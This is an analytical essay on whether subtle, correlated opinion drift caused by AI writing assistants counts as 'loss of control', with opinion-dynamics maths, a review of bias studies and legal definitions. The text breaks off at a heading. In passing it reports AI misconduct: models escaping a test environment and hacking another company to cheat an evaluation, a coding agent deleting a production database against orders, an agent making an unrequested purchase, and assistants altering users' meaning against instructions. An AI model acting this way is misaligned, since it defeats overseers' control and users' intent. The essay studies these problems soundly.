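# Whether diffuse, correlated influence from AI models counts as loss of human control

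## The question, with an example

AI models now help people write posts, emails and messages, and a model can lean slightly to one side of a public question. When one model edits the writing of millions of people, its lean affects all of that writing. The population's average opinion may then shift, even though no person planned the shift and no AI system is pursuing it. Researchers and lawmakers use "loss of control" to mean that humans can no longer direct an AI system, and some also use it when AI leaves humans less able to get what they want. Whether a slow shift in opinion counts as loss of control depends on what control is and who should have it.

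Suppose a country is debating whether to raise the retirement age, and most of what its people write to each other on the subject passes through one AI assistant that tidies their prose. Each person's support for a higher age can be scored from 0 (firmly against) to 100 (firmly for), and the average starts at 50. The assistant's edits move messages slightly toward 70, so a message at 50 comes back a little more supportive and a message at 90 a little less. The writers glance at the result, think it reads well, and send it. Their friends read the edited messages, adjust their own views somewhat, and reply through the same assistant. Over time, average support settles near 56.

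Nobody at the company chose the 70 or wrote it down. It is a by-product of training. The model does not pursue it either, because it edits one message at a time and has no record of public opinion in the country.

The country is invented, but Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues describe the mechanism in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026). They had nine language models from five families edit human-written arguments and posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. The models shifted the texts anyway, for example towards gun control and against atheism. The figure of 56 follows from the team's equations for how opinions spread, given chosen values for how strongly the edits pull and how firmly people hold their first views. Tsirtsis and colleagues measured the edits but simulated the spread rather than observing it in a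 real population, and they call for a large user study that would do so.

### The terms

A *disposition* is a stable tendency in how a model answers, whether or not anyone intended it. The pull towards 70 is an example. Calling it a disposition doesn't imply that the model wants anything, since a loaded die also has a disposition to land on six.

*Diffuse* influence consists of many small effects on many people, each too small to matter alone. One edit might turn "we may have to work longer" into "we will have to work longer". Removing any single edit or user would barely change the average.

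Influence is *correlated* when it pushes many people in the same direction because it has one source. A million human editors would have slants too, but much of the effect would cancel out because some would favour a higher retirement age and others would oppose it. The slant of a single assistant does not cancel out, however many people use it. Competition between assistants may not do much to balance this slant, since Tsirtsis and colleagues found largely similar leanings across model families, perhaps because developers train on overlapping internet data.

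*Drift* is a slow change in the average views or values of a population, whatever its cause. A recession can cause drift, and so can a generation growing old.

*Steering* is influence that aims at an outcome and changes when the outcome fails to arrive. A lobby group that wants support at 70, sees it stuck at 56 and buys more advertising is steering. The assistant's edits can look like steering, because they pull harder on a message the further it sits from 70. But a spring also pulls harder the further someone stretches it. If a strike drove support down to 40, the assistant would apply the same rule as before to messages that now happened to lie further away, and no part of it would register a shortfall or try something else. (The "steer" in the paper's title is looser and needs no aim.)

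*OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, July 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had escaped a controlled test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. That is closer to what most people picture as loss of control than the case of the retirement-age assistant, which does its ordinary job and breaks no rules.

Specialists have terms for both. In *active* loss of control, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), AI systems behave in ways that circumvent or oppose human oversight. In *passive* loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems, out of trust or under competitive pressure, and human control weakens without any system working against it. The retirement-age case is passive if it is loss of control at all, but it fits that description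 only loosely, because the citizens handed over the wording of their messages, not the decision about pensions. A related thesis, *gradual disempowerment*, holds that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them there step by step.

### Four variants

The case as told leaves several facts open, and the verdict on control may turn on them.

- Nobody notices. Pollsters record the rise and put it down to an ageing population. People take their new views for their own, and the company never tests its assistant for a leaning on pensions.
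- The company notices and keeps the leaning because it suits it. An internal test turns up the pull towards 70, and the managers, who would rather see longer careers than higher payroll taxes, leave it in place. A person has now made a decision, if only a decision to leave something alone. The managers would be steering if they also watched the polls and strengthened the pull whenever support lagged.
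- People reflect and endorse their new view. The press reports the leaning, citizens read unedited arguments from both sides, and most of them conclude that a higher retirement age is right.
- The change cannot be undone. The company removes the leaning and support stays at 56. This needs an assumption that the basic equations of Tsirtsis and colleagues do not contain. In those equations each person keeps an original opinion for good, so the average returns to its old course once the edits stop.

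The variant in which the company keeps the leaning resembles a real case on X. The platform's "Explain this post" feature uses the chatbot Grok to add context to what a user is reading. Tsirtsis and colleagues reproduced the feature for 78 posts about abortion, half pro-life and half pro-choice, and found that Grok's context backed the pro-life posts more often. They traced the difference to one line in X's published instructions, a request for insights that challenge mainstream narratives. Without that line, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The audit shows that a company can add or remove such a leaning by editing one sentence, though it doesn't show that anyone at X wanted this result.

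### Three questions that are easy to confuse

We can test whether the drift happens by measuring how far the edits move a text, how many people accept them, and how much readers change their minds. At present, the evidence is good for the edits but weaker for the effect on whole populations.

Whether the drift is bad depends partly on people's values and their views about pensions. Someone who thinks the current retirement age will bankrupt the state may welcome the six-point shift but still dislike how it happened.

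Whether this counts as loss of control depends on the definition of control, and on who could have noticed the drift, who could have stopped it, and whether anyone still can.

One way to separate the last two questions is to reverse the case. If the assistant's neutral point is 30 instead of 70 and everything else stays the same, average support falls to about 44, by the symmetry of the simple model. Most people who welcomed the first drift will regret this one, and vice versa. But the relation between the citizens and the assistant is the same in both cases, so anyone who sees a loss of control in only one of them is objecting to the policy.

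Loss of control and harm can also occur separately in principle. A public could study a ruinous pension plan carefully and still vote for it, doing something bad while fully in control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) discusses the work of Nyholm, who holds that control over oneself is usually good but control over other people, as in slavery, is not. So showing that people have lost some control does not by itself show that they are worse off.

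### Why the label matters

Even if everyone agrees that support moved from 50 to 56 and why, it matters whether this is called "loss of control", because that has become a term in law and policy. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, list a California statute (Senate Bill 53), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, all of which attach duties to loss of control. They looked for a definition that the field shares and did not find one, so companies and regulators have to decide for themselves what the term covers.

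In Europe, the decision affects which risks a company must assess. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers that follow the EU code must always assess four: loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyber offence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They assess other risks only if they identify them first. If the retirement-age drift is loss of control, the company has to look for it. If it is not, the nearest category is harmful manipulation, but the assistant has no strategy, and the code ties that category to the *strategic* distortion of beliefs.

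The rest of EU law offers little protection. Tsirtsis and colleagues think biased edits are unlikely to count as a systemic risk under the AI Act. The Act's stricter rules for systems that influence elections apply only to systems *intended* for that use. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to address risks to civic discourse, but the team doubts that courts would count biased edits as such a risk without firmer evidence that they cause harm.

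In the United States, the label "loss of control" has less legal effect than one might expect. A California State Assembly analysis of Senate Bill 53 lists loss of control among reportable incidents only where it causes death or bodily injury, so nobody would have to report the drift whatever they called it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds it unclear whether the matching provisions in California, New York and Illinois cover even the Hugging Face break-in. The label may have more effect on what companies publish in advance. A new California law requires AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue to disclose how they assess the risk that their technology could escape human control, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026).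 A company that reads "escape" literally will cover break-ins in its disclosure and leave out editing.

The label also influences which tests a company runs. A test for active loss of control might put an agent in a sealed environment and watch whether it tries to escape or deceive its overseers. The retirement-age assistant would pass because it tries neither. Testers would have to feed it thousands of messages and measure the average shift in stance to find its leaning. Asking the assistant for its opinion would not be enough, because the models that Tsirtsis and colleagues studied spoke favourably of atheism when asked directly but tended to edit posts against it.

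Emergency plans fit the drift worst of all. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that in October 2026 a White House task force told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately, and three US agencies published voluntary practices for incident readiness and response. Such plans are designed for an event that somebody discovers on a particular day. So are California's deadlines of 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours where danger is imminent (Wharton, *Developments in Accountable AI*). The EU code sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm, and *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* (TNW) points out that unintended behaviour with no concrete consequence has no obvious reporting deadline. A rise of six points has no particular day from which to count a deadline. Classifying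 it as loss of control, without changing anything else, would assign it to people whose main tools are containment and shutdown.

Stretching the term also carries a risk that Stix and colleagues call "crying wolf". If officials hear "loss of control" applied to things that fall well short of it, they may come to doubt the serious cases as well. Stix and colleagues propose grading events by severity and persistence, with economic damage as the common measure. Events that cause less than roughly $1.4 billion in damage count only as "deviation", and human disempowerment is left out of scope as too uncertain. The retirement-age case is hard to grade this way because it is hard to put a price on a six-point shift in public opinion, and if parliament does raise the retirement age, the state's budget could well benefit.

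Chin and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, that most discussion concerns losing control of the AI itself and neglects control over the things people care about, which people can lose without any AI gaining it. They add that loss of control in this sense has long been possible. Their definition can include the retirement-age case, but it may also include a popular newspaper that has leaned one way on pensions for forty years, and few people would want an AI emergency plan to cover that.

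## How one model's leanings can move a whole population

A single assistant's slant does not cancel out across its users the way the slants of many human editors largely would. A short formula from statistics shows how much of the slant remains in the average.

### Why a common source matters

Let the lean of a conversation be the number of points by which it pushes someone's view, up or down. Suppose that N conversations each carry a lean that is zero on average and has standard deviation σ (roughly, its typical size). Suppose also that any two leans have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of all N leans then has variance

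$$\sigma^2\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right].$$

To see where this comes from, split each lean into two parts. One part is common to every conversation and has variance ρσ². The other belongs to that conversation alone and has variance (1−ρ)σ². Averaging leaves the common part as it was and divides the variance of the private parts by N, because they largely cancel. For σ = 5 points and a million conversations, this gives:

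| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the average lean |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 points |
| 0.04 | about 1 point |
| 1 | 5 points |

A correlation of 0.04 is so small that two users who compared their edited messages would see almost nothing in common. Yet the average lean across a million conversations is typically 200 times larger than it would be with no correlation, because the million average out no better than 25 independent conversations would. The parts of the lean specific to each conversation have already cancelled out, so ten million conversations would leave the same one-point lean.

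The leans are "zero on average" only in the sense that nobody knows in advance which way an assistant will lean on a given topic. Once a company releases a model, the common part is fixed for each topic, perhaps up one point on pensions and down two on nuclear power. The formula gives the expected size of the shift on a typical topic, but not its direction.

Competition between assistants reduces this variation less when their leans are correlated. Suppose five equally popular assistants divide the market, each perfectly consistent in its own lean. The standard deviation of the average falls from 5 points to 2.2 if the five leans are unrelated, but only to 4.6 if they correlate at 0.8.

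### What the edits do to a text

Tsirtsis and colleagues asked the nine models to edit arguments and tweets that other researchers had already labelled as for or against a topic. They used everyday requests, such as to improve a post or make it more engaging. For each text, they worded the request three ways and collected five outputs per wording. Five classifiers (programs that sort texts into categories) then jointly scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with typical texts from each side. The bias of an edit is the edited text's score minus the original's.

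One of the nine, Google's Gemma 3 12B, shifted tweets by a statistically significant amount on all six topics in the tweet collection. It moved them towards approval on five and towards disapproval on atheism. The five include both Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. An ordinary political leaning would not favour both, so part of the effect may be a tendency to make posts more affirmative regardless of what they affirm.

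*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) offers some support for that reading. It put 107 issues from the Swedish election to six models in neutral wording, and none of them opposed any proposition most of the time. The paper notes that the choice and wording of the propositions may have contributed. If assistants do tend to agree with propositions, the drift in the retirement-age case could depend on how the country phrases its debate. The same assistant might favour "raising the retirement age" in one country and "protecting the retirement age" in another. But a tendency to agree can't fully explain the models' leanings, because when Gemma turned arguments about the death penalty into posts, it reversed 22% of those in favour and only 0.3% of those against.

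Reversals like these are common. Gemma turned 61% of posts against feminism into ones the classifiers scored as favourable, and 0.4% went the other way. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the experiment, the figures were 19% and 1%. In one case, a model rewrote a tweet about melting ice and replaced a hashtag calling climate change a hoax with one for climate action. Tsirtsis and colleagues left such reversals out of their main results because a writer would probably notice and reject them. Those results therefore cover subtler biases, in which a post moves along the scale but stays on the same side.

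The scoring is the weak point. The classifiers agreed with the human labels on 87% of the tweets and 90% of the arguments, but only 82% on feminism, and an edit that just made a post more polite might change its score. However, when the team told Gemma to support conservative or liberal views, the measured bias moved as expected, so the scores do respond to stance. Tsirtsis and colleagues acknowledge that human readers would still be a better test.

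### A model of how opinions spread

To get from edited messages to public opinion, the team extended a model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In it, people repeatedly revise their opinions by averaging what they originally thought with what they hear from others. With the assistant added, the rule is

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i\, x_i(0) + (1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\, f(x_j(t)).$$

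- $x_i(t)$ is person i's opinion after t rounds of discussion, and $x_i(0)$ is the opinion that person started with.
- $\lambda_i$ is stubbornness, the weight that person i keeps on the starting opinion. At 1 nobody else has any effect, and at 0 the starting opinion counts for nothing.
- $W_{ij}$ is the share of person i's attention that goes to person j. The shares add up to 1.
- $f$ is the assistant's edit, which turns the opinion that person j holds into the opinion that others read. This is the only new element. If $f$ changes nothing, the rule is the original one from 1990.

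Tsirtsis and colleagues use a straight-line edit in their proofs, $f(x) = mx + (1-m)\nu$, where $\nu$ is the neutral point, the one opinion the assistant leaves unchanged, and $m$ is the weight the writer's own opinion keeps. In the retirement-age case, $\nu$ is 70 on the hundred-point scale and $m$ is 0.8, so the assistant moves every message a fifth of the way towards 70. A message at 50 comes back at 54, a one-off bias of 4 points.

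If everyone's stubbornness is 0.3, each person's next opinion is a weighted average of three things: their starting opinion (weight 0.30), what other people really think (0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56), and the assistant's neutral point (0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14). The neutral point has the same effect as an extra acquaintance who always says 70, which Tsirtsis and colleagues call an "invisible neighbor".

Average support starts at 50 and rises to 52.8 after one round. That is less than the 4 points that the edits added, because people hold on to part of their starting view. But in the next round they write from 52.8, the assistant edits those messages upwards too, and the average reaches 54.4. It then goes to 55.2, 55.7 and 56.0, and settles at 56.4. The general result, for equally stubborn people who each exert as much influence as they receive, is

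$$\text{final shift} = \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)} \times \text{one-off bias} = \frac{0.7}{0.44} \times 4 \approx 6.4.$$

A shorter calculation gives the same number. People's influence on one another drops out of the average, because it only passes existing opinions around. The remaining weights are 0.30 holding the average at 50 and 0.14 pulling it toward 70, so it settles 32% of the way from 50 to 70. The calculation also shows that the average cannot pass 70 however long the discussion goes on, a limit that talk of "amplification" can hide.

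Amplification isn't guaranteed either. The final shift exceeds the one-off bias only if $m(1-\lambda)$ is greater than $\lambda$, which with these edits means stubbornness below about 0.44. If people were more stubborn than that, the assistant would still add 4 points to a message at 50, but public opinion would shift by less than 4 points. The equations also don't specify how long a round lasts. It could be a day or a year, so we can use them to work out where support ends up but not whether it gets there before the vote.

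### Simulated populations

Tsirtsis and colleagues then ran their rule on real social networks, including one of 81,306 Twitter users with about 1.8 million follower links. They replaced the straight-line edit with curves fitted to Gemma's actual edits. In the main runs on abortion, 60% of users let Gemma edit everything they posted and the rest never used it. The average opinion moved in the direction of the edits, as the theory predicts, and the shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias.

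That figure is the maximum over many settings, and it depends heavily on how easily people change their minds. In the linear theory, the multiplier cannot exceed $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is stubbornness, the weight people give their own starting opinions. At a stubbornness of 0.3 the limit is 2.3, and reaching 8.9 would require a stubbornness of about 0.1 or less. The simulation isn't bound by this limit, because its edits are nonlinear and some accounts have far more followers than others, but its shifts also grew as stubbornness fell. The shift was greatest where opinion was nearly balanced and the edits favoured the minority side. The size of the shift also depends on the size of the bias, since 8.9 times a bias of half a point is less than 5 points.

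Other assumptions also affect the result. Every user who adopts the assistant accepts every edit for all 100 rounds. They all use the same model, so no rival leans the other way. Readers take an edited post as the sincere view of the person who posted it. No news, party campaign, strike or other outside influence reaches them. The editing model never changes, so there is no feedback from retraining on edited text. Some of these assumptions inflate the drift, but leaving out retraining may understate it.

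The team relaxed two of these assumptions in a variant where people are less likely to use the assistant when they hold strong views, and become less stubborn when their friends disagree with them. In the simulation, the first change enlarged the drift and the second shrank it, the opposite of what one might expect. Intuition is evidently a poor guide to how these systems behave, and the results may be sensitive to details that nobody has measured.

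Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated groups by having language models play the people, rather than by using opinion equations. In 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, the simulated participants talked to each other for several rounds, and in most settings also consulted an AI assistant. The researchers compared the final ratings, on a five-point scale, with those of groups that had no assistant. In mixed groups, an assistant told to be neutral changed the average rating by 0.07 points. One told to disagree with the user changed it by 0.12, or by 0.21 if it also had a profile of the user. In groups of like-minded people, the neutral assistant changed the average more, by about 0.12 points, apparently because it pulled participants back from the extremes they would otherwise have talked each other into.

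This is weaker evidence for drift than one would expect from the number of discussions. The measure counts a group as influenced whether it moved up or down, so the result can't show that an assistant pushes everyone the same way. The simulated people may also share the assistant's leanings, since both are language models. Grisold and Schneider present their results as hypotheses to test on humans.

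### What writers accept and readers absorb

Experiments with people can replace some of these assumptions with measurements. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political propositions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version from the writer's rating, notes or full paragraph, which the writer could edit until they felt it reflected their opinion. Writers changed only 23% of these versions, mostly by a few words. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better.

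In a follow-up experiment, some writers saw a warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warning had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text or preferred it. The simulation's assumption that 60% of users accept the edits is therefore plausible, although people may be more careful with a message to their boss than with a paragraph for a survey.

Röttger and colleagues also measured the effect on readers. Nearly 8,000 people rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. Paragraphs written with AI moved them 1.41 points further on a hundred-point scale than paragraphs people had written alone. The difference was 2.87 points for paragraphs in which the assistant had most changed how the writer came across, and there was no detectable difference for those in which it had changed little.

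Edits may affect the writer too. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment by Maurice Jakesch in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those whose AI assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that view.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, extended this to political issues such as the death penalty, with 2,582 participants. An AI assistant offered slanted suggestions as people typed, and their attitudes moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Attitudes moved even among people who accepted none of the suggestions.

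In the opinion model of Tsirtsis and colleagues, an AI edit changes what a person's friends read and affects the writer only later, through the friends' replies. If people also come to believe what the assistant writes for them, the model understates the drift. It is hard to say by how much, because the researchers in both co-writing experiments slanted the assistant on purpose, and an unintended default lean would usually be weaker.

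Researchers at Yale and Rutgers directly tested whether a model's default lean influences readers' opinions (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026, *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*). They had 1,912 Americans read short accounts of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the 1968 student protests that led universities to create ethnic studies departments. Some people read summaries based on Wikipedia. Others read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had either told only to write as a historian and teacher or asked to adopt a liberal or conservative outlook. All the texts were factually accurate. Readers then answered questions on related matters, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

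Readers of the Wikipedia text averaged 3.47 and readers of the default GPT-4o text averaged 3.57, a difference equal to 2.5 points on a hundred-point scale. Readers of the deliberately liberal version averaged 3.67, so the default text's unrequested slant had about half the effect of the requested one. In further checks, GPT-4o gave similar liberal framings to many comparable events by default.

The default effect is small and fragile. When Shu and colleagues analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, they found no significant effect of the default text in any group, and a further statistical test moderately supported there being none. Smaller groups make a small effect harder to detect, but this is still a reason for caution. The effect is also measured relative to Wikipedia, which may have a slant of its own. Participants answered the questions straight after reading, so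 we don't know whether the change lasted a week. Karell, the senior author, says in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* that the effects could compound for people who often use chatbots for facts. That is a reasonable guess, but each person in the study read only two short texts.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports experiments with 76,977 participants in which the researchers instructed models to persuade people on political issues. The results show what someone could do by deliberately using a chatbot to persuade, but they don't measure the effect of an assistant that nobody told to persuade. The evidence on that effect comes from far fewer people.

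### One direction or two

The retirement-age case depends on an assistant that pushes supporters and opponents in the same direction. Several studies find that AI instead pushes both sides away from the middle.

Röttger and colleagues found that writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a hundred-point scale when they used AI assistance than when they wrote in their own words. This happened to people on both sides of an issue. All three assistants had much the same effects on how readers saw the writers, so the influence is correlated across companies. But the assistants share a confident, emphatic style, which strengthens whatever position the writer started from.

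Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Stance Drift*, their study of changes in the position a single message conveys, not changes in public opinion. They asked a model to argue for a position of set strength, such as "agree" or "disagree strongly", and then had the same model read the argument without context and judge its position. With ordinary instructions, none of the nine models recovered the original position more than 70% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 preserved strong positions almost perfectly, but preserved "agree" only 15% of the time and "disagree" 14%. For seven of the nine models, the most common error was to turn a moderate position into a strong one on the same side.

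Some of that error arises when a model reads the text. Liu and colleagues had nine people judge the arguments on only one proposition, and most of them did not see the extra strength that GPT-5.4 read into the "disagree" texts. So a person who reads an AI-written message directly may get a more accurate impression than one who asks an AI to summarise it.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is consistent with this. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed millions of comments in Reddit's largest political forum from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative. The change was large enough to move a typical user on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. Comments that looked AI-assisted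 tended to echo the post they replied to. Agreement with one's own side strengthened more than disagreement with the other side softened, so the two sides moved apart.

Wang and colleagues could not observe who used ChatGPT, so they inferred it from signs such as comment length and how predictable the wording was. They also measured what people posted, which may differ from what they believed. Their study is still the nearest thing to a field test of the mechanism, and its main result is not what would happen if ChatGPT pushed all its users in the same direction. Such a push could explain a smaller result in the same data, a slight leftward shift among users near the political centre.

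A push away from the middle can still move the average. An assistant might add 5 points to every supporter's message and subtract 5 from every opponent's. If the public is evenly split, the average does not change. If 60% are supporters, average expressed support rises by one point (0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5). The direction of the shift depends on which side is the majority, so the same assistant would lower average support in a country where most people were opponents. The straight-line edit cannot represent this, because with $m$ below 1 it always draws messages together.

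How far an assistant adapts to its user therefore affects how correlated its influence is, and different companies' assistants adapt to different degrees. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested assistants with scripted users who were identical except for their stated politics. On contested topics, GPT accommodated users of every leaning, while Gemma almost always declined to take a position. Claude refused most users, and Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers.

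These differences should lower the correlation between assistants when people ask for opinions, but they may matter less when people ask for edits. The Gemma models that Tsirtsis and colleagues tested refused edits for only about 1% of the tweets, and one of them shifted tweets on every topic.

Even a lean that looks like the model's own may be partly a guess about what the user wants to hear. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) asked models which answer an anonymous questioner wanted. On average, they named the answer associated with Democrats 75% of the time and the Republican one 11%. This is only suggestive, because what a model reports about its own reasoning may not match how it reaches an answer. But if a model makes the same guess about every anonymous user, it affects the public just as a built-in lean would. The guess varies between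 users only when they reveal which side they are on, as they often do in a message about pensions.

Real assistants probably both shift everyone a little in one direction and push people further towards the side they already favour. The editing experiment is good evidence for the first effect, and the studies of polarisation are good evidence for the second. None of this research compares the size of the two effects on a single topic over time, which a forecast for pensions would need.

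### How solid the six points are

Researchers have measured the early steps of the retirement-age case. Assistants change the stance of texts that they should leave alone, most writers accept the changed text, and readers respond to it immediately after reading. Researchers have only modeled the later steps, in which small effects add up over many messages and spread from friend to friend, and the network amplifies them.

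The table below shows how that gap affects the final number. It applies the formula to different levels of stubbornness, with the assistant still moving messages a fifth of the way to 70. The last column assumes that only 63% of messages include the edit, because the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study preferred the AI version in 63% of cases. It also assumes that people who accept edits are otherwise typical.

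| Stubbornness λ | Shift if everyone accepts the edits | Shift if 63% do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.9 points | 10.6 points |
| 0.3 | 6.4 points | 4.5 points |
| 0.5 | 3.3 points | 2.2 points |
| 0.7 | 1.6 points | 1.0 point |

Stubbornness changes the result about tenfold, but nobody has measured it for AI-edited messages, while acceptance, which researchers have measured, makes only a moderate difference. Experiments by Röttger and colleagues give a rough hint about stubbornness. AI made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and moved readers 1.41 points further, so readers' opinions shifted about a third as much as the writers' apparent opinions. In the opinion model, that would correspond to a stubbornness of about 0.7 and a drift of one or two points instead of six. The comparison is loose because those readers saw a single paragraph by a stranger, and people may give more weight to friends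 they hear from every day.

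## Definitions that ask whether people control the AI system

Most official definitions of loss of control depend on whether people can still direct, correct or switch off the AI system itself. The company behind the retirement-age assistant can easily do all three, so under most of these definitions the case does not count as loss of control. Under some, the answer depends on two or three words in the definition. The size of the drift, whether one point or six, matters only where a definition sets a threshold of harm.

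### Systems outside anyone's control

The International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts contributed to, is the closest the field has to a consensus document. In its latest edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". They think such a scenario requires capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the access and opportunity to do so.

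The assistant has, to a small degree, one of the listed capabilities, persuasion. Bengio and colleagues define it by its effects, as the ability to convince others to hold certain beliefs or take certain actions. But the drift is not loss of control under this definition, because the assistant doesn't use persuasion to weaken anyone's oversight and the company could retrain or withdraw it at any time.

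It may still be *misalignment*, which the same report defines as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society. An editor that moves people's meaning towards 70 when it should preserve it fits that definition. Bengio and colleagues treat such unwanted outputs as a separate and more ordinary problem than loss of control, which they think would require far greater capabilities, used in sophisticated ways against oversight.

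The wording has changed since the 2025 edition, which required "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues complained that this left it unclear whether a case would count if recovery were possible but very expensive. Under the new wording, it does. The change helps the retirement-age case qualify as loss of control only if the thing to regain is public opinion, which might be expensive to move back. Regaining control of the assistant is cheap.

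Bengio and colleagues say in a footnote that their chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind. They describe the passive kind as wide adoption of AI that undermines human control because people over-rely on it for decisions "or other important societal functions". That last phrase makes the definition broader than the 2025 edition's, which covered delegated decisions, as summarised in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Public discussion is arguably a societal function, and the citizens in the retirement-age case did come to depend on the assistant for it, so the drift fits the passive category better than it did under the 2025 definition.

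The footnote refers readers to a chapter on human autonomy, which partly covers similar scenarios. The chapter defines autonomy as self-rule, which includes having values and motives that are one's own rather than the result of manipulation or deception. It also discusses information environments that AI has shaped. The drift fits better here than anywhere else in the report, but the chapter is about what happens to people's capacity to think and choose, so a reader looking for loss-of-control risks could easily skip it.

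*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is a research agenda that came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 13 countries. It keeps the older phrase about having no clear path to regaining control, but broadens it to explicitly include scenarios in which people passively cede control. It also describes a route to losing control in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

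An assistant that words most of a country's messages about pensions has some cultural influence. But this definition requires AI systems to end up outside human control, which can happen if people cede control passively. The citizens ceded the wording of their messages to an assistant that the company still controls. The drift could be an early step on the slow route to losing control. The country would be much further along that route if the assistant shaped opinion on every subject and the country depended on it so heavily that no government dared to switch it off.

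### Whether the company can "reliably direct" its model

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU code of practice defines loss of control more broadly, as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify ...". The loss doesn't have to be permanent, and the model doesn't have to resist, although most of the causes the code lists are behaviors like deception, self-replication and power-seeking.

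The company can modify the assistant and shut it down, but it has arguably lost the ability to "reliably direct" it. Because the definition joins the three abilities with "or", losing this one would be enough to count as loss of control. In the experiments by Tsirtsis and colleagues, the models shifted the texts despite instructions to preserve each writer's voice and meaning. The code also lists misalignment with human intent among the possible causes of loss of control. If a company tells its assistant to leave people's opinions alone but the assistant keeps changing them, the company seems to lack reliable direction in one respect.

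Stix and colleagues reject this sort of literal reading because it would mean that loss of control is already happening. One AI coding system wiped a production database after explicit instructions not to change anything, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought a product when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. They doubt that the code's drafters meant to cover such mishaps, partly because the code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. That standard excludes a single deleted database, but it might not exclude a leaning in an assistant that most of a country uses, since the leaning reaches millions of people from the first day.

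A stronger objection is that nobody in the retirement-age case has tried to direct the assistant's views on pensions. The company never tested whether the assistant leaned one way, so we can't infer that it couldn't have removed such a lean. Some evidence suggests that trying would help. As Tsirtsis and colleagues added more conservative viewpoints to the instructions, the models' lean in favour of abortion weakened and eventually reversed. Deleting one line from Grok's instructions had much the same effect on its lean on abortion.

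So developers can shift a model's leaning. It is less clear that they can remove it on every topic at once, and a general instruction to preserve meaning evidently doesn't do so. The contrary reading therefore fails in the case described here, where the company was careless with a model it could direct. On the literal wording, it would hold if a company had found the leaning, seriously tried to remove it and failed.

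Engineers who work on aircraft or nuclear plants might reach a harsher verdict. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from that field to AI. The method treats a system as a controller that keeps a process within set limits, using sensors to monitor the process and actuators to correct it. Control has failed when the process leaves those limits, even if every component works as designed.

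Suppose the limit is that edits must keep the writer's meaning. The company is then the controller, the assistant is the process, and the company's tests are the sensors. If the company doesn't test whether edits favor one view on pensions, the assistant can stay outside the limit for years without being corrected. On this view, the company has lost control of one property of its product, or never had it. This is a reasonable use of the word "control", but it makes every undetected product defect a loss of control.

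The method is harder to apply to public opinion, because a controller would have to decide what range of views on pensions was acceptable, and nobody in a democracy should have that job. Barrett and colleagues say their work does not yet fully cover systems without a single controller.

### The gap in the EU code

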